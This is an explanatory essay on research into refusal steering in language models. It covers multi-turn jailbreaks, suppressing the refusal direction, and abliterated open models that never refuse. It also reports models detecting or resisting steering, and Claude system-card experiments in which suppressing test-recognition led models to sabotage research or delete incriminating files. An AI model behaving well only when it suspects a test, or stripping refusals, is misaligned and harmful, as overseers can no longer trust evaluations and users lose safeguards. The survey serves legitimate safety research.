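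Bodin and colleagues used the public training data of Tülu 3 8B to find a better steering vector for refusal. They scored each vector from 0 to 1 by how often it could change whether the model refused. Vectors from three safety datasets used in the model's training averaged 0.96, compared with 0.89 for vectors from four other datasets. But the same three datasets also did better on Llama 3.1 8B, averaging 0.91 compared with 0.82, although Llama is not known to have trained on any of the seven. The three datasets may contain clearer examples, so the result is weak evidence that a model's own training data are especially suited to finding its refusal direction.

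### Does control over refusal make it robust?

To defend against harmful requests, a model has to produce the refusal direction from whatever the user writes, and its later layers have to act on it. In a steering experiment, the researcher adds the direction directly. So even if one direction controls refusal, training a model to produce it on harmful requests would not necessarily make its refusals hard to get around.

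Some attacks prevent the model from recognizing the harm. In a Crescendo attack, the user begins with innocent questions and works toward the harmful one over several turns. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined successful attacks of this kind on Llama 3 8B and its circuit-breaker version. Both models tended to represent the conversations as closer to harmless than harmful. A defense that responds to harmful internal states may therefore not activate.

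A model can also recognize that a request is harmful and comply anyway. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) cites this separation between harmfulness and refusal to criticize defenses that treat refusal as the main safety signal. The paper includes circuit breakers among these defenses, but the criticism applies less well to them because their training targets the internal states behind harmful answers. It does apply to a defense that only strengthens the refusal direction, because later layers can learn to ignore that direction, as they did in the models that Zhao and colleagues trained to comply.

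Shah and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. After training each model with ACT, they averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's to get a direction. They then added this direction to the original model and subtracted it from the trained one. The first column below shows how often the trained attacker still succeeded against ACT, and the others show the steering results at the best strength found for each model:

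| Model | Attacks that succeed after ACT | Jailbreaks refused: original, direction added | Jailbreaks refused: ACT model, direction subtracted | Harmless requests refused: original, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 100% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 14% | 99% | 0% | 56% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0% | 72% | 5% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33% | 34% | 98% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1% | 53% | No usable result | No usable result |

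In Qwen3 1.7B, the direction switched refusal on and off almost perfectly, yet the attacker still succeeded against the trained model on 14% of requests. GPT-OSS resisted nearly every attack, even though the researchers found no steering strength at which the direction cleanly controlled its refusals. Good control over refusal was therefore not enough to make a model robust, and as far as these tests could show, it was not necessary either.

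The weaker steering results are hard to interpret. Phi-4 gave many empty replies when steered. Shah and colleagues think better-chosen layers or strengths might improve control in the last three models. In Gemma, subtracting the direction left the defense intact, so the defense may depend on changes that one direction doesn't capture.

Even the clean result in Qwen3 8B doesn't show that training can strengthen a direction identified beforehand. The researchers found the direction by comparing the model before and after ACT, so it describes part of what ACT changed. Steering with the direction also couldn't fully replace the training. At half the strength shown in the table, it caused no false refusals but stopped only 61% of jailbreaks. At full strength, it stopped all of them but made the model refuse a fifth of harmless requests.

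## Whether findings on small open models hold for larger and newer ones

Most of the experiments so far used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and few of those models reason before they answer. Many of today's leading models are larger, write long chains of thought before answering, and run only on their developers' servers. A finding could hold despite one of these differences but not another, so each needs separate evidence.

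### Larger models

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested Contrastive Activation Addition on Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They added or subtracted a refusal vector at one layer at a time and measured how often the model then picked the refusing answer. The largest effect they could get shrank as the models grew. With $x$ for billions of parameters and $y$ for the peak effect, they fitted this curve:

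$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$

It gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly all of the decline is between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a further fivefold increase in size changes almost nothing. The curve also has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three models, so a close fit is little help in predicting the result for a fourth.

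Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it is applied. Larger models may instead need the vector applied at greater strength; the paper describes a search over layers but not over strengths. Subtracting the vector had more effect than adding it at every model size, which the team attributes to safety training having already moved the models close to maximum refusal.

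The test also used only multiple-choice questions. Arditi and colleagues measured written replies in models of up to 72 billion parameters. When they suppressed the refusal direction without a system prompt, Llama 2 70B complied with about as many harmful requests as the 13B version, and Qwen 72B complied with slightly more than Qwen 7B. In these results, the refusal direction does not steadily weaken as models grow to that size. Suppression removes however much of the direction is present, so researchers don't have to choose a strength for each model.

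For other behaviors, the results are mixed. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on 16 combinations of dataset and steering method, scoring each for successful steering, coherence and variety. The smaller model did significantly better in eight and the larger in two. The smaller model also had higher average steering success across all the combinations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports the opposite trend in the Pythia family, where the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The average effect more than tripled over the same range, though both measures leveled off after 2.8 billion.

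Perhaps a model has to reach a certain size before it represents a concept clearly enough to steer, and becomes harder to steer beyond some larger size. Neither study covers a wide enough range of sizes to show this. *What Can We Actually Steer* cites other research from 2025 in which larger models were not necessarily more steerable.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before its answer, and the answer depends on that text as well as on the request.

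Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models. Three of them learned to reason by distillation, which means training on text written by a larger model. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, by reinforcement learning and explicitly taught it to consider safety policies in its chain of thought. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, the researchers sampled up to five chains of thought, then up to five answers from each chain.

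On many requests, the chain of thought a model had written strongly affected whether it refused, which would not be expected if the outcome had been settled before reasoning began. For the same request, one chain led to refusal every time and another to compliance every time. On other requests, particularly with GPT-OSS and Qwen3-8B, the models refused whichever chain they had written.

The researchers then examined requests where the reasoning made the difference. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS, the outcome emerged more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without its full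 function, and warn that findings on them may not transfer to models trained differently. They can't be sure that distillation is the cause, because GPT-OSS is also more than twice the size of the distilled Llama.

They also repeated the refusal-direction experiment. Suppressing the direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Scores on reasoning benchmarks also typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, whereas Arditi and colleagues had found almost no loss of general ability in most of their 13 models. The refusal direction seems harder to separate from other abilities in reasoning models.

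Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, took the distilled Llama and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered the model away from refusal while varying the reasoning it had in front of it when it answered. The table gives results for the most effective layer:

| Steering during the answer | Reasoning before the answer | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
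| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where reasoning written under steering reversed about half of the refusals even though the researchers did not steer the model during the answer. The text had carried part of the effect. In the second row, the original reasoning kept the model refusing in most cases even while the researchers steered it against refusal.

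Yang and colleagues conclude that the activations and the chain of thought jointly maintain refusal, so steering the activations alone is not enough. But holding the original reasoning fixed is an artificial condition. In the earlier tests on chat models, steering affected everything the model wrote. The equivalent here is to let the model reason under steering, which reversed 94% of refusals. One vector was therefore still enough to control refusal in this model, although some of its influence now passes through written text.

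The 70% figure is harder to interpret because the main results don't include a test in which the researchers removed the reasoning without steering. Removing the chain of thought might have eliminated some of those refusals by itself, since it puts a reasoning model in a situation that was rare in its training.

The two teams reached very different verdicts on steering, even though both tested the same distilled Llama. One team suppressed a direction, while the other subtracted a vector. They also scored replies differently. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a judge that gave higher scores to specific and convincing answers, while Yang and colleagues used a classifier that only marked replies as safe or unsafe.

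Yang and colleagues labeled 50 replies by hand and found that a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" recognized only 36% of this model's refusals, while a safety classifier from Meta recognized 84%. Arditi and colleagues had earlier used a phrase list as one of their two measures. Anyone who relied on such a list for this model would mistake most of its refusals for compliance.

All of Yang and colleagues' figures come from one distilled model, whose developer documents no safety training specific to it. GPT-OSS did have such training, and Shah and colleagues found no steering strength at which their own direction cleanly controlled its refusals. This is a reason to doubt that the 94% figure would hold for reasoning models in general.

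### Will models notice steering and correct for it?

The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering with a single vector may soon fail. Steering already works only within a range of strengths, between too weak and too strong. The post predicts that as models get better at understanding the text they have produced, they will recover from stronger steering until no usable strength remains. The author is mainly concerned with plans to use steering to stop models from recognizing that they are being tested.

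The author had Claude test this on Google's Gemma 3 models by asking them what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). A vector made from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" was meant to make them answer "owl", and five simple Python problems measured the damage to other abilities. The smaller models gave the wrong answer at strengths that left their coding mostly intact, but the larger ones became incoherent before they answered "owl". On two more questions, tested only on the three smaller models, the range of strengths that worked without much damage also narrowed with size, though one question, about planets, was unexpectedly easy to steer.

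Commenters were not convinced that this generalizes. One pointed out that the experiment used the simplest form of steering, and that larger models may have more complicated representations that need better vectors. Another recommended steering at more layers, and reported no clear limit when using a different method on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters. The author agreed that better experiments were needed and thought that a specific false fact was probably an unusually hard target, since larger models may store facts more redundantly. But the author worried about the trend across model sizes, because if steering keeps working only when researchers invent better methods, it is a poor basis for a safety plan.

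The experiment says little directly about refusal, since a vector can make a chat model refuse without making it state anything false.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) provide more careful evidence that models can recover from steering. They asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them toward unrelated topics at every token. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities and steered it toward body positions, it began to write about standing and sitting. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the steering was still on.

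Llama 3.3 70B made a successful restart of this kind in 3.8% of 4,877 replies. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, did so in fewer than 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 replies without steering. The researchers say they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. They also steered the 70B model earlier, about 41% of the way through its layers compared with about 60% for three of the smaller models, which gave it more layers in which to recover.

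A restart might mean that the model detects interference with its activations, or only that it is responding to the off-topic text it has already written. To test this, the researchers gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of Llama. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, so the text alone is enough to cause a restart. Staying on topic afterward is harder to explain. Steered continuations averaged relevance scores of 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Having recent on-topic text to follow explains about half of the improvement, and the wording of the correction could explain the rest.

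A recovery rate of 3.8% is too low to obstruct steering yet, but it may be easy to increase. When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting, the rate of successful restarts rose to 14.8%. McKenzie and colleagues point out that recovery would hinder both attackers who steer a model toward harm and developers who steer it toward safety, though they tested neither case.

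Noticing steering and resisting it turn out to be separate abilities. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report whether a vector had been added to their activations and which concept it stood for. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. They also tried to steer five of the models into giving wrong answers to factual questions, before and after the training:

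| Model | Steering detected, before → after | Steered into the wrong answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% → 90.8% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6% → 85.5% | 24.2% → 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% → 50.0% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% → 43.3% | 33.0% → 42.6% |

Without training, the models hardly ever noticed steering. Size made no obvious difference, since Llama 3 70B detected it only 1.7% of the time. After training, the models noticed steering much more often but were also easier to steer into wrong answers. Part of that increase in wrong answers arose because the original models often wrote gibberish at high strengths, which doesn't count as the wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent. Training also lowered Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K's math problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, and raised the share of harmful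 requests Qwen2.5 32B complied with from 1% to 23%, even without steering.

The detectors detected vectors that pointed in roughly the same directions as those used in training, but missed nearly all vectors built by principal component analysis. A developer could therefore probably evade such a detector by building the vector differently.

Low detection rates may understate how much a model detects internally. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite concurrent work in which open models showed internal signs of detection that faded in the final layers. They also cite tests in which Claude models reported injected concepts only unreliably. High detection rates also need some caution. For most of its experiments on Gemma 3 27B, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used the layer and strength at which the model detected injected concepts most often.

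### Steering inside closed models

Developers can run steering experiments on their own closed models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, describes an attempt to learn whether the model behaves well partly because it recognizes tests. The researchers collected 14 vectors that seemed related to this recognition. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders. The other four came from single pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. Turner and colleagues had used nearly the same method on GPT-2 XL.

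The main test had 100 invented situations that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test in over 80% of them, and it never misbehaved. Steering against any of the vectors meant it did this significantly less. Steering against some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8% or 9% of cases. Ten random features, applied at the same size as the chosen ones, produced no misbehavior, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

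The effect of steering depended heavily on the test. Misbehavior rose from zero to a few percent in situations that invited the model to sabotage research, but stayed at zero in a test about financial crime. An earlier snapshot of the same model responded much more strongly to steering than the finished one, so the strength of the effect can differ even between versions of one model that are the same size.

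Anthropic acknowledges that it chose the steering strengths by trial and error, excluded garbled replies, and can't rule out that the vectors also contain something related to good behavior. In one case the steered model deleted incriminating files without comment, and Anthropic says steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

Anthropic continued this line of work in 2026. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes that model's system card as reporting that similar steering modestly increased some misaligned behavior, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. This result is more relevant to refusal, because a model that cooperates more with misuse is refusing less. But Anthropic notes in the card that the model may recognize misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case the steering would have removed something it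 also relies on with real users. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes more experiments of this kind on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes a section on white-box analysis in its discussion of how reliable its alignment assessment is.

These results count against the strong form of the claim that steering will soon stop working, because vectors built by simple methods changed the behavior of models far more capable than Gemma 3. The results don't show that one direction controls refusal in Claude, because Anthropic was steering against the recognition of tests. No one outside the company can repeat the experiments or try other vectors.

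### What the gap between open and closed models leaves open

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones have usually ranged from a few months to about a year, depending on the benchmark. A short lag in scores doesn't show that findings on open models will apply to closed ones, because models with similar scores may have been trained to refuse in different ways or may represent harmful requests differently.

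The four open models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied were trained in quite different ways. Alibaba skipped reinforcement learning for Qwen3-8B and trained it to imitate a larger model, while OpenAI trained GPT-OSS with methods similar to those it used for its closed model o3. A distilled model could match a closed model's math score even if it learned to refuse by imitation. For research on refusal, how a model learned to refuse probably matters more than its benchmark scores.

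Researchers seldom steer the best open models. In 2026, Yang and colleagues published results on an 8-billion-parameter model built from Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. The largest model that McKenzie and colleagues tested dates from December 2024. Most of the published evidence on steering would still concern small or old models even if open models became as capable as closed ones.

Developers with both open and closed models could directly test whether findings transfer between them. Google could measure the refusal direction in Gemma and Gemini with the same requests and scoring, and OpenAI could do so with GPT-OSS and its closed reasoning models. Without releasing weights, they could report how many refusals the direction controls in each model and how much suppressing it reduces general ability.

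## Cheap experiments and the standard of evidence

Most steering research uses small models, partly because they are cheap to run. One complaint is that low costs have led to a large number of weak papers. This is true only if steering studies became cheap, their number rose, many of them are weak, and low cost is the reason. There is good evidence that the number rose, but hardly anyone has tested the last two claims.

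### What a steering study costs

A typical study needs a downloaded model of 1 to 9 billion parameters, a graphics card that can hold it, and a few hundred prompts. Computing a difference in means involves no training. Many teams publish their code, so a newcomer can start from a working experiment. Arditi and colleagues, who published theirs, put the computing cost of applying their method to a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5. That doesn't include the researchers' time or the experiments that led them to the method.

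Searching for good settings can take far more computing than building the vector. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes a full search as the usual practice for teams with enough computing power. If a researcher tries 32 layers at 5 strengths on 100 prompts, the model generates 16,000 replies. At 512 tokens each, the limit that Arditi and colleagues set, the replies total about 8.2 million tokens. One GPU can do this with a small model, but a 70-billion-parameter model needs about ten times as much computation as a 7-billion-parameter one.

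Grading the replies is also cheap. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) is a study by two independent researchers on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Producing the conversations took hours of computing. Grading them with an AI judge took about 1,000 calls per model, which ran in minutes and cost almost nothing.

No figures track the cost of such studies over time. Steering already took little compute when Turner and colleagues worked on GPT-2 XL. Researchers studying refusal saved mainly by being able to download a model that had already learned to refuse, instead of training one.

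### How fast the literature grew

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives the clearest count. Among papers on adapting language models at computational linguistics conferences and NeurIPS, the number with the word "steer" in the abstract rose from 3 in 2020 to 188 in 2025. This count includes papers that steer models with prompts and misses papers that only use terms such as "representation engineering". It also leaves out blog posts, unpublished preprints and other large conferences. Research on language models grew quickly overall in the same period, but that growth and the flaws in the count are unlikely to explain a sixtyfold increase.

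*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* analyzes 87 papers published up to August 2024. Of these, 58 had only academic authors and 8 had only industry authors, so most of the work was done outside industry. Much of it did not concern safety training, since 164 of the 229 experiments used models that had not been through RLHF.

### How many of the papers are weak?

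No one appears to have graded or tried to replicate a representative sample of steering papers, so there is no good estimate of what share are weak.

The same survey, which is the closest thing to an audit, found that only 35% of papers reported how steering affected the model's other capabilities. Of the 87 papers, 60 mainly proposed improvements to methods, 22 mainly applied them, and 3 mainly evaluated them. The survey also describes a survivorship bias in which papers that introduce a method rarely show where it fails, while neutral evaluations often find weaknesses.

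*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, includes a small audit. One person assessed ten deliberately chosen papers, and two people later assessed 30 more. None of the papers seemed to have a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. But the two later assessors worked from abstracts and metadata, and a paper can discuss its assumptions without mentioning them in the abstract. The audit also covers interpretability in general, and its stated limitations rule out using it to estimate how common the problem is.

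Other evidence is expert opinion. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) says that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or qualitative judgments, which raises concerns about cherry-picking. *RepBench* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers test most representation engineering methods on data made for a single paper, though it also presents an alternative. Researchers involved in the evaluations by Tan and colleagues and by Pres and colleagues have complained that many steering papers ignore or underestimate side effects. Peer reviewers may have made similar criticisms, but nobody seems to have collected their reports on steering papers.

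### Recurring faults

Several faults recur in steering studies, and most of them tend to make steering look better than it is:

| Fault | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| One small model | The effect may be peculiar to that model |
| Phrase matching | A reply that apologizes and then complies counts as a refusal, and an unusually worded refusal counts as compliance |
| Multiple choice only | The vector may change which letter the model picks but not what it writes |
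| No prompting baseline | A sentence in the prompt might work better |
| No random-vector baseline | Any vector of the same size might have the same effect |
| Settings tuned on the test prompts | The best of many settings may owe its score to luck |
| Unchecked AI judge | The judge's mistakes can look like effects of steering |
| No measure of side effects | The model may have become worse at everything else |

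Aamir and Bin Adil show that results from a single model can be misleading. They asked two models trivia questions, challenged the answers, and measured how often the models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched in 49.7% of cases when asked "Are you sure?" and in 37.7% when the user claimed to be upset. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 37.8% and 52.4%. Separate studies of each model would have reached opposite conclusions about which kind of pressure works better.

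The same study found that text matching produced large errors. If a model says "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", a search for "Mars" counts the answer as correct, although the model has just rejected Mars. Text matching put the rate at which the models gave in about 18 percentage points lower than an AI judge did for Qwen, and 24 points lower for Llama. Using phrase lists to detect refusals can fail just as badly, as Yang and colleagues found with a reasoning model.

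AI judges also need checking. In an early run, Aamir and Bin Adil's judge appeared to find no incorrect answers, which would have given a 1.5-billion-parameter model perfect accuracy on trivia. The software that read its verdicts searched for "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT". The researchers caught the error because they had read some of the conversations and seen the model make mistakes. They later checked borderline verdicts by hand but did not compare the judge with a full set of human labels.

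*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes AI-judged free text as the standard way to evaluate steering, and adds a test that needs no judge. The model chooses between a true and a false answer, each labeled with a letter, and the researchers compare the scores it gives the two letters. They average the results over three random orderings of the answers. Multiple choice has its own weaknesses, but a method that does well on both tests is less likely to owe its success to a lenient judge.

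Weak baselines may explain some disagreements in the literature, since a team proposing a steering method has little incentive to improve the prompt it is compared against. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* counts 18 comparisons in which representation engineering controlled behavior better than prompting, and 7 in which it did worse. Most of these comparisons come from papers on representation engineering, which biases the count in the method's favor, according to the survey. In *AxBench*, which compared many methods directly, prompting performed best.

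*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) follows better practice. It marks the steering results that outperform prompting and reports coherence alongside the intended effect. Its graphs also include steering strengths at which both the trait and coherence decline, so readers can see where steering becomes too strong.

A test of general knowledge may miss important side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites recent work that found steering for a harmless purpose can make a model easier to jailbreak. A researcher who steers a model to be more concise, for instance, would need to test its refusals as well as its general knowledge.

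### When 12 refusals become 20

Suppose a model refuses 12 of 100 harmful prompts normally and 20 of them with a steering vector. If the two sets of replies were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{100} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100}} \approx 0.052$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the 8-point increase, from about −2 to 18 points, so the vector might do nothing or might more than double the refusal rate. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. Reporting only the 8-point increase would create such confidence here.

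The two sets of replies are not independent, however, because the prompts are identical. This calls for a paired test, such as McNemar's, which considers only the prompts on which the outcome changed. If steering made no difference to the refusal rate, each of these changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The table shows four ways to go from 12 refusals to 20, and how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven:

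| Newly refused | No longer refused | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.9% |
| 13 | 5 | 9.6% |
| 18 | 10 | 18.5% |

The first row is fairly strong evidence that steering increases refusal, and the last row is weak evidence. A reader who knows only the totals can't tell them apart. In the last row, steering would also have reversed 10 of the 12 original refusals, which matters to anyone who wants to use the vector as a safeguard.

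Suppose the researcher got this result by trying 32 layers at 5 strengths, 160 combinations in all, and reporting the best one. With a useless vector and the usual 5% threshold, 160 independent tests would produce about eight false positives, about four of them in the hoped-for direction. The tests are not really independent, because neighboring layers and similar strengths tend to give similar results, but reporting the best of them still makes a false positive more likely than running a single test.

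The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.03%. Even the first row of the table would then fail, because passing would take 13 new refusals and no reversals. This correction is too strict for tests that overlap as much as these do, but it shows how much a search can weaken the evidence for a result.

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) alludes to a 2009 study in which Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon's brain and found apparent activity when they did not correct for the number of comparisons.

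A researcher can avoid most of the problem by choosing the settings on one set of prompts and testing them once on another. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports an experiment that did this with five random splits of the questions. The researchers chose the layers and strength on validation questions, then measured success on separate test questions. They were comparing sources of activations for building a vector. The alternative sources raised the success rate by 0.20 to 0.41 over the baseline, and every interval for these gains excluded zero. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* reports that even a very small validation set led to results comparable to those of a full search, so this precaution need not require many extra prompts.

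The test set also has to be large enough. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tests on 32 open-ended prompts and cites Arditi and colleagues among the precedents for its sample sizes. But Arditi and colleagues used their sets of 32 to choose a direction, then tested it on 100 prompts of each kind. At a refusal rate near 50%, the 95% interval is about ±17 percentage points with 32 prompts and ±10 with 100. The main conclusions of *Sweep Less, Steer More* are more reliable than this suggests, because they rest on medians over 15 combinations of behavior and model.

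In the example, a rise from 12% to 20% on 400 prompts would have a confidence interval of about 3 to 13 points, even without a paired test. Running the extra 300 prompts on a small model would take little additional compute.

### A direction that disappeared

Aamir and Bin Adil also looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will give in when a user objects. They first computed the difference in means between 26 conversations in which Qwen gave in and 26 in which it held firm. They tested the resulting direction with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving in scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. The direction scored 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5.

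That score came from the same conversations the researchers had used to find the direction. Each activation contained 1,536 numbers, about 30 times the number of conversations. With so few examples and so many numbers, a difference in means can separate almost any two groups. The researchers then set aside all the conversations about one question, found the direction from the rest, and tested it on the ones they had set aside. They repeated this for every question, and the score was 0.53.

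They repeated the test with more conversations and a second model. They also shuffled the labels 20 times to see what scores the method would produce from meaningless data:

| Model | Score on unseen questions | Threshold from shuffled labels | Required score, set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.548 | 0.581 | 0.70 |

As a control, the researchers used the same method to distinguish prompts that contained an objection from prompts that did not. It scored a perfect 1.000 in both models. But the two sets of prompts also differed in length and format, which made the test very easy, so the result doesn't show that the method could have found a subtle direction.

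The results also don't show that steering would have failed. The researchers had decided in advance to test the direction's causal effect only if it passed, so they never tested it. A direction may be useful for detecting a property but bad for steering it, or the other way around. The study is much more convincing as a warning against testing a direction on the data used to find it.

### The 2023 dispute over prior work

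When Turner's team first presented activation addition in an online forum post in 2023, readers argued about how original it was. A machine-learning researcher posting as Dan H asked for a more thorough discussion of earlier work. Confusing formatting had led him to think the related-work section covered only two papers, when it covered 14. He also pointed to a December 2022 paper on "task arithmetic", which the post mentioned only briefly in a footnote. In task arithmetic, a researcher calculates how fine-tuning changed a model's weights, then adds or subtracts that difference to change the model's behavior.

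Another critic objected to the post's description of activation additions as a new way to interact with language models. He saw them as an adaptation of well-explored ideas, since researchers had already changed activations in vision models to control their output. A defender replied that task arithmetic requires fine-tuning on a lot of data, while activation addition needs only a few words of text and no training. Dan H then asked whether this efficiency meant worse performance. Another participant agreed that a direct comparison of the two methods would be sensible, for example on reducing toxicity.

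The critics had good reason to ask for that comparison, because without it readers could see that activation addition took less compute but not whether it worked as well. The objection about originality was unrelated to whether the vectors worked. The team moved the discussion of related work out of the footnotes and added a paragraph about task arithmetic.

Participants also disagreed about whether a forum post should meet the standards of a journal article. One suggested treating a post as a submission and the comments as its peer review, which is roughly what happened here. Dan H warned that if researchers got credit for their first informal post instead of their first full paper, they would rush out fragments before doing careful work. Dan H was concerned about rigor, but blamed the way researchers assign credit, not the ease of running experiments.

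### Is low cost to blame?

No one seems to have compared the quality of low-compute and high-compute steering studies. A fair comparison would take papers from the same year and have people grade them without knowing how much compute each team used.

Some faults in this research come from a lack of money. *HyperSteer* (2025) reports results only for Gemma 2 2B and gives limited computing power as the reason. Human raters also cost more than an AI judge. If experiments were even cheaper, researchers could test more models and use larger samples.

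Other faults have little to do with cost. Writing a good baseline prompt or generating a random vector costs little, but a researcher still has to think of doing it. Well-funded teams can have similar problems. Anthropic, for example, chose steering strengths for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by trial and error.

Quick, easy experiments most plausibly do harm through repeated testing. When each attempt takes minutes, a researcher can try hundreds of settings, behaviors and prompts, then write up the one that worked. Easy experiments also allow more people to publish, so the number of weak papers could rise even if their share stayed the same.

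### What cheap experiments have contributed

Cheap experiments help newcomers learn and let people check each other's work. *A replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'* is a post by a blogger who was partly trying to learn the tools of the field. The blogger tried to make Gemma 2 refuse by amplifying the output of a few attention heads, as Arditi and Obeso had done with Llama 2-Chat. This failed in the 2-billion-parameter model and worked in the 9-billion one only when the heads' contribution was more than 26 times its normal size. Steering with a difference vector produced refusals in both models, but neither method could suppress them.

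This is weak evidence by itself, because the blogger hand-picked the test objects and did not report a comparison with random vectors, a check that is especially important at such a high strength. But it suggests that the result for the difference vector carries over to new models more easily than the result for the heads. The blogger also reported failures that a paper introducing a method might have left out.

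Many of the more important negative results, including those of Tan and colleagues and of Braun, also came from inexpensive work on small models. Few of the surveyed papers did such evaluations, though. Low cost made results easier to check, but most researchers used it to propose new methods.

Shared data could make these checks easier. Li and colleagues compiled 44,387 texts covering 94 concepts and behaviors from 337 public datasets, so that researchers can build a vector from one dataset and test it on another. In one experiment, they tried to match representations of the same target from separate benchmarks, choosing among 16 targets. They were right 20.6% of the time when each representation came from one benchmark and 33.9% when it came from three, compared with about 6% for guessing. Accuracy improved for all 12 models. A vector built from a single dataset therefore probably reflects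 some quirks of that dataset, and a researcher with a small model can average over several datasets with little extra effort.

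## The same access lets others remove refusals

The open weights and methods that need little compute, which helped researchers study refusal, also helped people who wanted models that never refuse. They used the research to make altered copies of open models and shared them online. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report published by WXXI News, puts the number of these copies on Hugging Face at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

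These copies exist because companies published the weights of their chat models and researchers separately published what they had learned about refusal. Either decision could have made misuse easier, but the effect of each should be measured against its own baseline.

### What the numbers measure

The 6,000 models all come from one recent technique. A counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha reports that they outnumber models on Hugging Face that people altered in other ways. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so older methods were also widely used.

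A tenfold rise in listings doesn't mean a tenfold rise in use, because one popular model can lead to many altered versions and developers also released more open models over the same period. Download counts are also an unreliable measure of use, because automated systems inflate them. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times investigation, the maker of one tool claims that people have used it to create more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads between them, but he has an interest in large figures.

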